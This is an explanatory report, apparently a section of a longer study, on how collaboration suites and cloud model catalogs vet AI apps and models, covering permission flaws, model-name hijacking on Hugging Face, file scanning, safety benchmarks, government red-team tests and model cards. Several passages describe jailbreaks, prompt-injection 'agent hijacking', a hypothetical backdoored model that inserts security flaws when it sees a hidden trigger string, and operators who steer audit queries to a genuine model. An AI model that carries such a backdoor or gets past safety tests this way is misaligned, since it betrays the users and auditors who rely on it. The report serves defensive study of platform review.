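Researchers found gaps in the review of workplace apps before most of those apps used language models. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao, Ceccio and colleagues (2022) examined how apps and users interact in Slack and Teams. They couldn't inspect the apps' code, which runs on the developers' servers, so they built their own attacks to test the platforms' permission systems. Their test apps could read messages without permission, start fake video calls and merge code into a company's software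 without a user's approval.

The weaknesses were in the permission systems, so a reviewer who carefully checked each app's requested permissions could still have missed them. The platforms have since changed many of their rules, and the study is not a guide to which attacks would work today. But Slack still doesn't review code, and AI apps have given developers more reasons to ask for access to messages.

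Studies of custom-chatbot stores deal more directly with AI. In OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, people could publish their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. Some GPTs used "Actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service. *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 119,543 GPTs and 2,596 Actions gathered over four months, and compared the data each Action collected with what its privacy policy disclosed. Only 5.8% of the Actions had policies that clearly disclosed what they collected. Some Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited.

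The researchers worked largely from the Actions' own specifications and policies, so a platform could have found many of these problems using documents it already had. That makes the result more troubling for Slack and Microsoft, which also rely on what developers declare. But neither study measured those companies' current reviews, and a store that let almost anyone publish a chatbot probably reviewed submissions less carefully than one that installs and tries each app.

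For *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour, Del Alamo and colleagues (2025) built a system that automatically sent prompts to GPT chatbots and used a language model to judge whether the replies broke OpenAI's usage policies. They tested 782 GPTs offering romance, cybersecurity help or academic work, and 58.7% gave at least some sign of breaking the rules. They chose categories where violations were likely, so the rate for the whole GPT Store was probably lower.

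They traced most of the violations to OpenAI's underlying models rather than to changes the GPTs' creators had made. A reviewer who read only a creator's instructions, as Microsoft does when it checks a declarative agent's manifest, would have missed those violations. OpenAI owned both the store and the models, so it could have fixed the problem in the models. Slack, by contrast, can only refuse the app or ask its maker to use a different model.

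### What each platform requires about the model

In this table, "no" means the rules described above contain no such requirement. The entries for Apple and Google are based on their 2024 and 2025 rules.

| Platform | Must the developer name the model? | Must it report a change of model? | Must it show a safety test? | Main rule on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Yes, but Slack has accepted a company's name | Not expressly; changes to operation or disclosures need a new review | No | No training of LLMs on Slack data |
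| Microsoft Teams apps | No | Not expressly | No | Users can report harmful content, and the developer must act |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents | No | Not expressly | No, but agents must comply with Microsoft's Responsible AI checks | No harmful content; permission before calls to outside servers |
| Google Workspace Marketplace | No | No | No; some apps need a security assessment | No training of generalized models on Workspace data |
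| Apple App Store | No, but users must learn where their personal data goes | Presumably only if personal data goes to a new recipient | No | Explicit permission before sharing personal data with third-party AI |
| Google Play | No | No | Not for listing, but Google may ask for test records | Users can report offensive content inside the app |

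## Testing what a model does and whether it is the model declared

A cloud provider that holds a model's files can trace them to their source, scan them for malicious code and test how the model behaves. Once the model is listed, the provider or an outside auditor can test whether customers are still getting that model.

### Where the files came from

The most basic check is whether a file comes from the developer named on it. A developer can sign a model file with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the file since. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. But a signature doesn't show whether the developer's original was safe, and it works only if the platform knows which key belongs to the developer.

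Many open-weight models are modified versions of earlier ones, so a platform also needs to know which model the developer started from. For this, it can often rely only on what the developer reports. The license shows whether the platform may host the model and whether customers may modify it or use it commercially. Checking the license can keep out a model that the seller had no right to sell, but it does not show how the model behaves.

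A platform that fetches a model by name alone can get the wrong files. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how this could happen with models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name. When an author deleted their account, the account name became available again, so anyone could register it and upload a different model under the same full name.

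Sometimes customers would have had a warning, because the model would have stopped working when its author left. But if the author had first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address and the model kept working. Anyone who then registered the old name would break the redirect and receive those requests, with no interruption for customers to notice.

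Saraf and Balassiano found models with missing authors in both Google's and Microsoft's catalogs. In each case they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it from the catalog. The code ran on the machine hosting the model, and in Microsoft's cloud this gave them a foothold in the customer's environment. They removed the code after the demonstration. Google had put a green check mark beside models it had verified could run on its service, but the mark did not show that the original author still controlled the files.

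Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared, labels them "verification unsuccessful" and prevents customers from deploying them. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed, and they described no specific fix by either company.

They advise customers to "pin" a model, which means requesting one exact version instead of whatever is currently stored under its name. An impostor's upload would have a different version identifier, so the request should fail instead of fetching the wrong files. Customers can also keep a scanned copy in their own storage. Either way, customers have to collect the developer's later fixes themselves.

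### Scanning the files

Attackers can hide malicious code in a model's files, so Microsoft uses a scanner from the security company HiddenLayer. Microsoft says the scanner looks for malware, for known and previously unknown security vulnerabilities, for code that could run commands or contact outside servers, and for signs that someone has tampered with the model's internal structure.

Only some models in the catalog go through the scanner. A post co-written by Hiep Dang of HiddenLayer says that Microsoft scans open models before adding them to its curated collection. At the time of the post, Microsoft didn't scan models that customers had fine-tuned, models imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models sold as a service, such as OpenAI's. Microsoft itself promises the scans only for its "highest-visibility models". A notice on the model card shows customers whether Microsoft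 has scanned that model.

For a few models, including DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. It still warns customers that "no scans can detect all malicious action" and that they should decide above all whether they trust the model's developer. But many customers choose a model from a large platform because they can't judge the developer themselves.

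One of Microsoft's four checks, "backdoor detection", covers only suspicious code and network calls. Security researchers also use "backdoor" for a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. That kind of backdoor needs no malicious code because the behavior is stored in the model's weights. Such a model can pass a file scan, so a platform also has to run the model and see what it does.

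### Testing behavior

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Microsoft added safety leaderboards based on public benchmarks to Foundry in June 2025, as a preview. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a main ranking and five more specific ones, which together use three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What the score leaves out |
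|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often prompts designed to draw out harmful content succeed; Microsoft ranks models separately for standard harms, harms that depend on context, and copyright violations | Harms outside its seven categories, which include cybercrime, weapons, misinformation and harassment |
| ToxiGen | How well a model recognizes implicit hate speech about 13 minority groups | Whether the model would write such speech itself |
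| WMDP | How much a model knows about sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Whether the model would share that knowledge with someone who asked |

Of the three benchmarks, only HarmBench measures whether a model does something harmful when prompted. A model could get an excellent ToxiGen score and still write hate speech, and a high WMDP score is a sign of dangerous knowledge that good safeguards might keep from users. None of the three would detect that a meeting-notes app records decisions that nobody made.

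Liu acknowledged that no open benchmark covers all of model safety. Some have become too easy to tell the best models apart, and others don't match the risk they are supposed to measure, so a score can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The leaderboards include a chart of safety against quality, which helps customers choose among models that Microsoft has already listed.

Red teaming can find problems that a fixed set of prompts misses, because the testers can change their approach after each refusal. The results depend on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying, so a more determined attacker may still succeed where a team found nothing.

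#### Government tests of open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models with both benchmarks and automated red teaming. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how CAISI framed a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn real flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. A platform that tested the model with only the openly malicious requests would have badly overestimated the model's safeguards.

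CAISI also tested for "agent hijacking", which is prompt injection through the emails, calendar events and documents that an AI agent reads. It started with 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked on GLM-5.2, and then used an automated system that kept developing new ones. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed US models.

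On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models and less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, for example by changing the weights to remove its tendency to refuse. A catalog could list a version altered this way, and the original model's refusal scores would not apply to it.

CAISI's results also do not transfer directly to a cloud catalog. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as a company might on its own machines, but tested the US models' refusals with their usual safeguards on. It warns that tests through a hosted service could give different results, especially for safety. A cloud provider's filter might block some harmful answers, but Microsoft's default filter has no category for cyberattacks and would probably block few requests for attack code.

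CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed a second Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

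The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

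Earlier that month, CAISI had reported a lower ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, 21.4% instead of 24%. A platform that refused models scoring above 22% would have accepted GLM-5.2 with a score of 21.4% and rejected it with a score of 24%. Seemingly minor testing choices can affect results. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

Some of CAISI's most widely reported findings are about ability, such as the gap described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A buyer can use that gap to judge how capable the model is, but not how safely it behaves. For earlier DeepSeek models, NIST also reported security shortcomings and censorship in the models' answers.

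### How many tests are enough

Even a good test can miss a rare failure if the tester doesn't repeat it often enough. Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of requests. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs to bring that probability down to 0.05. The number of tests required is therefore

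*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. For small values of *p*, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| Failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Expected failures in two million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 200 |

An app with 10,000 users who each send ten requests a day would receive two million requests in a month of 20 working days. If it failed on 0.1% of them, users would see about 2,000 failures that month, but a reviewer who ran 299 tests would have only about a 26% chance of seeing any.

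A small test can rule out only high failure rates. By the same formula, a model that refused all 30 requests in a set the size of CAISI's cyberattack test could still have a true failure rate as high as 9.5% on similar requests, at the same 95% confidence level.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rewording one meeting transcript 299 times doesn't produce 299 independent tests, because the model may handle every version the same way. The reviewer also has to recognize failures, and to find an invented decision, someone must compare the notes with the transcript. At five minutes each, 2,995 comparisons would take about 250 hours.

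#### Failures behind a hidden trigger

The calculation does not work when someone has deliberately hidden the failure. A developer could train a model to behave well unless a document contains a certain eight-letter string, and then to insert a security flaw into any code it writes. There are about 209 billion possible strings of that length. A tester who tried them at random would need more than 600 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding the right one, and would first have to guess that the trigger was an eight-letter string.

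Running more ordinary tests doesn't help, because the failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the model. Without the trigger, the rate is zero, and the model could pass a million tests without anyone learning what it does when the trigger appears. An attacker who knows the string can raise the rate to 100% at any time. Because the attacker may need only one failure, the expected number of failures in two million requests is also meaningless.

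Jailbreaks raise a similar problem, although nobody has to plant them. People looking for them build on requests that nearly worked rather than sending random ones. Random testing gives a reasonable estimate of how often ordinary users will meet accidental failures, but a much poorer estimate of what a determined attacker can do.

### Whether customers still get the same model

All these results apply to the model that the platform tested. The company running the service could later switch to a cheaper model without changing the name on the listing, which is called model substitution. It could also quantize the model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory and computing power.

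Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check whether it is the model declared. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers usually identified their family and developer, but were almost never reliable about their size or whether they were quantized. An operator can also add a hidden instruction for a model to identify itself as a different one.

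Writing style is more useful for telling different models apart than for telling a model from its quantized version. In earlier research, a trained classifier identified which model had written a text about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used similar classifiers to distinguish models from their quantized versions, accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. A large Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.84%.

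#### Comparing answers with a reference model

A more formal method, called model equality testing, compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from the service and the other from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. The auditor measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions where they contain the same token, a word or piece of a word. The auditor then calculates

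difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To test whether it is too large to be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

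An operator can defeat this test by substituting another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest service.

Honest operators also make testing harder, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. It uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how unlikely the words in each answer are. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, tends to shift this measure for a whole batch of answers, while a substitute model produces individual outliers. The test adjusts for the shift in the batch and then counts the outliers.

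Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that they had classified as honest, each offering one of two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real answers from other models. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

They compared it with model equality testing and with the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how the service's answer to a prompt ranks among answers from a trusted copy of the model. After they adjusted both methods to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitution in the main tests.

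The new test was weakest at detecting an older release of the same model. In one set-up with long answers, it detected the older version at most 7% of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests. In up to 99% of audits, it also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to customers' prompts. An auditor would have to allow for such instructions when testing a cloud provider that adds a safety prompt, as Microsoft does with Grok 4.1 Fast.

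Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use the method on open-weight models but not on Claude or GPT.

#### Fingerprinting and what audits have found

An auditor can fingerprint a model without its weights by sending it questions that different models answer differently and comparing the answers with a database of known models. Two research groups have used this method on companies that resell access to well-known models.

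Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to proprietary models in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed a fingerprint test of whether the model was the one declared. Another three matched the declared model but differed noticeably from the official version.

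The researchers measured their methods' error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves, three of them with a substituted model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the declared model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. If all 24 commercial endpoints had served the models they declared, fingerprinting should have raised fewer than one false alarm on average. Model equality testing made more mistakes and missed almost 19% of substitutes.

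The fingerprints are better evidence that a model was replaced than of which model replaced it. At two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and GLM-4-9B should have scored much lower. The substitute may have been a stronger model that wasn't in the database.

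A fingerprint test can also miss a drop in performance, because it checks only which model is running. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three services, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services were running the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

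Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten unnamed commercial resellers. They put 55 questions to 24 models through the developers' official APIs and trained software to recognize each model by its answers. They then put the same questions to the resellers five times.

Nine of the resellers offered GPT-5. The software recognized 97% of the official GPT-5's answers, but the share it recognized from each reseller ranged from 13% to 97%. The share was above 90% for four resellers and below 50% for three. The low results suggest that some resellers substituted another model, but hidden settings or shortened prompts could also have changed the answers.

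We can't tell from either audit how often models are substituted in the large cloud catalogs. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's OpenAI service, and the shadow APIs they studied were mostly run by individuals who disclosed little about themselves. The findings are more worrying for app stores and collaboration suites, because an app maker can buy model access from a reseller without telling the platform.

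#### Watching for changes over time

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes within individual services, including those from established providers. Some APIs report the probabilities that a model assigned to the most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and watched for lasting shifts in these probabilities. They estimated that this would cost 14 cents a year for one endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

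Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models. Microsoft's Azure had two suspected changes across four endpoints, and OpenAI had none across 19. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so the Azure results aren't evidence of substitution. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

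Some tests for changes in a model need the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the reseller OpenRouter supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests. The method uses prompts for which a tiny change in the model is likely to alter the answer. Its developers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

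An auditor can also compare several providers of the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a monitoring service that does this and shows which provider differs from the others. The comparison would be less useful if most providers had made the same undisclosed change.

#### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to prove which model is running instead of inferring it from the answers. The operator runs the model in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The chip produces a signed statement that identifies the software and weights loaded there, and the customer checks it against the published identifiers of the approved model. If the operator had loaded a quantized version, the statement wouldn't match.

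Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a drop of just under 3%. With a single request, the drop was about 15%. Commercial services normally handle many requests at once, so a busy provider would probably see a drop closer to 3%, though a much larger model spread over many chips could behave differently.

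Attestation catches substitutions that are too subtle or too rare for statistical tests, but customers still have to trust the chip maker. The operator has to offer attestation, and someone has to publish the identifiers of the approved weights and software. Attestation also doesn't test whether the approved model is safe, so an approved model with a hidden trigger would pass every time.

### Which platforms can run these checks

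Amazon can apply the full range of checks to the models it runs in Bedrock. Microsoft can apply fewer to Claude in Foundry, and Slack can apply the fewest to the models behind its apps.

| Check | Cloud provider that runs the model | Catalog owner when the developer runs it | Suite that sees only an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and signature | Yes | Only if the developer shares the files | No |
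| File scan | Yes | Only if the developer shares the files | No |
| Safety benchmarks and red teaming | Yes | Yes, through the API | Only on the app as a whole |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Yes | With the developer's own API, or with the weights if they are public | Not reliably |
| Fingerprinting | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Hardware attestation | Can provide it to customers | Can ask the developer for it | Only with the app maker's help |

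Most of the identity tests require the tester to control the prompt, which an app prevents. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors often see only a fixed user interface and can't control the prompts or settings behind it. The meeting-notes app, for example, wraps each transcript in its own instructions and returns only finished notes. If Slack sent it a fingerprinting question, the app might summarize the question instead of answering it.

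Hardware attestation wouldn't solve this for Slack. The app maker could pass on a genuine attestation from a cloud host, but the app maker's server sits between that host and Slack, so Slack would still have to establish that the notes in its channel came from the host.

An operator can also cheat by recognizing tests and sending them to the declared model, while sending ordinary requests to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues warn that API providers could do this with well-known benchmark questions. A Slack app developer wouldn't need to recognize the questions, because Slack's reviewers use test accounts that the developer supplies.

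## What the model card in a catalog tells a buyer

Before choosing a model, most customers will read its catalog entry, which consists mainly of the model card. Few will send the model 3,000 prompts or compare its answers with a trusted copy. Microsoft makes Foundry customers responsible for reading the cards and picking a suitable model, which is reasonable only if the cards contain the information a buyer needs.

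### What a card should contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Their template has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version, date and license
- intended use, including uses that don't suit the model
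- factors that may affect performance, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photo
- metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group of people and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" is mainly concerned with models that work well on average but badly for some people. Face recognition systems had made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and researchers had found such faults only after the systems were in use. The paper's two sample cards cover a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

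A business that rents a language model from a cloud provider needs to know the exact version, the developer, the base model (the earlier model the developer started from), what went into the training data, and the intended use. It also needs test results with the method behind them, known failures, the license, where the model runs, and when the provider will retire it. The 2018 template covers most of this but not the base model, the hosting location or the retirement date. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed it, also accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and they didn't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

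### One model in three clouds

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use and modify the model. AWS lists it once, as *gpt-oss-120b*, and Google Cloud lists it once, as *OpenAI gpt-oss 120B*. Microsoft lists it twice, as *gpt-oss-120B* for a copy that Microsoft sells directly and as *OpenAI gpt-oss-120b* for one that the hosting company Fireworks AI runs.

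| | AWS | Microsoft, sold directly | Microsoft, through Fireworks | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely author | AWS | OpenAI, on Microsoft's form | Fireworks, on Microsoft's form | Google |
| Date of entry | None | None | April 2026 | None |
| Version | Two model IDs, one ending in "1:0" | 4 | 1 | One model ID with no version number |
| Base model and training data | None | None | None | None |
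| Intended use | Text generation, coding, reasoning | A list of capabilities | Coding, math, science and agents; blank for out-of-scope uses | Reasoning and calling other software |
| Test results | None | None in the main entry | None | "Near-parity" with OpenAI's o4-mini; no scores |
| Known failures | None | None | None | None |
| License | A link to the license | Apache 2.0 | "Other" | Apache 2.0 |
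| Longest answer | 16K tokens | 131,072 tokens | Not stated | 131,072 tokens |
| Where it runs | 15 named regions | Azure; no region in the main entry | Fireworks' cloud | United States |
| Retirement date | "N/A" | None | None | None |

The weights of gpt-oss-120b should be the same everywhere, but output limits and data-handling rules depend on the service. A company that tested the model in Foundry and then moved to Bedrock could find its longest reports cut off at about an eighth of their length. An employer that approved "gpt-oss-120b in Foundry" would have approved two services with different data rules, because Microsoft and Fireworks share customers' data when Fireworks runs the model.

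Even the license is hard to establish. Microsoft's form lists the license for the Fireworks copy as "Other", and Microsoft's *gpt-oss-20b*, an entry for the smaller model in the same family, listed "Custom" in September 2025. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b*, an entry in its own catalog, puts the model under NVIDIA's terms. A buyer relying on these labels might have its lawyers review a license they already know.

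Google describes the model as optimized for consumer hardware and says it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few consumer computers have a graphics chip with that much memory.

None of the four entries lists a test score or a known failure. AWS links to OpenAI's own card for information on the model's development and performance. It does the same for Amazon's own models, such as Nova 2 Lite, whose short catalog card links to a longer "service card". Bedrock's cards are closer to specification sheets, and a buyer who doesn't follow the link misses most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to contain.

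AWS gives better information about retirement than the others. AWS's *Llama 3.2 11B Instruct* gives a firm retirement date of July 7, 2026. AWS's *gpt-oss-20b*, which covers the smaller OpenAI model in Amazon's European cloud, gives August 5, 2026 as the earliest possible retirement date and sets a "legacy" period of at least six months. Both dates have now passed, but such notice gives a company time to plan a replacement.

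### What drops out on the way to the catalog

Catalog entries can omit information from a developer's documentation, as those for Meta's Llama 4 models show. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's documentation at length, including the parts about Maverick, a larger model in the same family. The table compares Meta's text with the two entries for Maverick, Microsoft's *Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8* and Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E*, which are much shorter and undated.

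| | Meta's documentation | Microsoft's Maverick entry | Google Cloud's Maverick page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public and licensed data, public Instagram and Facebook posts, people's interactions with Meta AI | None | None |
| Knowledge cutoff | August 2024 | None | August 2024 |
| Languages | 12 supported | "Multilingual" | None |
| Context window (the most text the model can take in) | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 524,288 tokens |
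| Images | Tested with up to five at a time | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Test results | Benchmark tables for the 16-bit version | None in the main entry, which is for the 8-bit version | None |
| License | No rights for companies based in the EU | None in the main entry | None |

The license is the most serious omission. Meta doesn't grant its usual rights over these models to any company whose principal place of business is in the European Union, though people there may use products that contain the models. A German manufacturer planning to build an app on Maverick needs to know this before it starts. It might still find out from Microsoft's separate license tab for each model or from a further card in Google's Model Garden console, but it would have to click through to them.

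Meta ran all its reported tests on the 16-bit version of the model, while Microsoft's Maverick entry is for an 8-bit quantized version. The scores therefore don't measure the version Microsoft sells, although Meta says the 8-bit version maintains quality and may well be right.

Maverick, which Microsoft sells directly, has a less detailed card than Scout, which Microsoft places in its partner and community group. Microsoft's separate risk documents for the models it sells directly may fill some of the gaps.

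A long card can be uninformative too. Under "Known limitations", Meta writes mainly about free expression and respect for users' autonomy. It then warns that the model may give inaccurate or objectionable answers and tells developers to do their own safety testing, but it doesn't name any task that the model does badly.

Some catalog entries are wrong. *meta-llama/Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct*, an entry in the consulting company Accenture's own catalog, dates Maverick's release to July 2024. Meta released the model on April 5, 2025, and the July date is impossible because the model's training data runs to August 2024. Accenture also calls Maverick a "compact" model with 17 billion parameters, but it has 400 billion and uses 17 billion of them at a time.

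Accenture lists Japanese and Korean among Maverick's languages, but neither is among the 12 that Meta supports. Google Cloud, on a longer page about Maverick, correctly notes that the model's pretraining data included 200 languages. But Meta treats use in unsupported languages as out of scope unless a developer has adapted the model for them.

### A card the developer wrote

Hugging Face publishes cards that developers write themselves. DeepSeek's card for its V3.1 model lists the base model, the amount of extra training on long documents, and the MIT license. It has 17 rows of benchmark results, with notes on how DeepSeek ran some of the tests. But it has no section on intended use or known failures, and none of the benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

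Details changed when other companies listed the model. DeepSeek gives a context window of 128K tokens, while Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1* gives 163,840. NVIDIA marks the methods for collecting and labeling the training data "Undisclosed". For test results, it refers buyers to the card for "DeepSeek-V3", an earlier model. This is probably a mistake, because NVIDIA's summary of the tests resembles the V3.1 card, but a buyer who followed the reference would read the wrong scores.

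### How complete cards are

Researchers found similar gaps before most businesses were choosing language models from catalogs. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared public model cards with the original proposal and found that the cards fell well short of it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were most likely to leave out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that this moderately increased downloads, which gives developers some commercial reason to write a good card, though not a strong one.

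The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose anywhere, so it shows how much information a catalog could pass on to buyers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

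Scores have fallen since 2024, but the two years aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. But some developers did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

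Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish plenty of test results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so buyers can't tell whether a high score reflects memory of the questions more than ability.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than those that focus on consumers or serve both. Releasing open weights did not reliably go with a high score. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely used, averaged 30. Training data remains the hardest thing to learn about. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*,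 part of the 2025 index, gave Meta a point for disclosing that it trained Llama 4 on public Facebook and Instagram posts, a fact missing from both Maverick entries.

### What EU law adds

The EU AI Act entitles some companies to more than a catalog shows them. Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They must give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

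- the intended tasks and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, distribution methods and license
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical requirements for integrating the model
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data

The documentation must also give the company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the annex doesn't list test scores.

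The duty took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date, such as Llama 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after the duty took effect. But the Act exempts models under a free and open-source license if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI's model probably qualifies for this exemption, so a company building on it may have no legal right to more information than OpenAI chose to publish.

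The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a Model Documentation Form. The form shows which items are for the European Commission's AI Office, which are for national regulators and which are for companies building on the model. It also has a field for developers of fine-tuned models to name the earlier models they used. Developers that sign the code agree to answer requests for further information from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

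None of this documentation has to appear in a catalog. The developer can send it privately, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. The Act does require the developer, not the platform, to publish one document, a summary of the content used for training, even for open-source models. The Commission's guidance asks developers to post the summary on their own websites and wherever they publicly distribute the model, which would seem to include catalogs.

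The maker of the meeting-notes app could therefore ask a model's developer for the Annex XII documents. An employer that only installs the app couldn't ask for them and would depend on what the app maker passed on.

### How a card goes wrong

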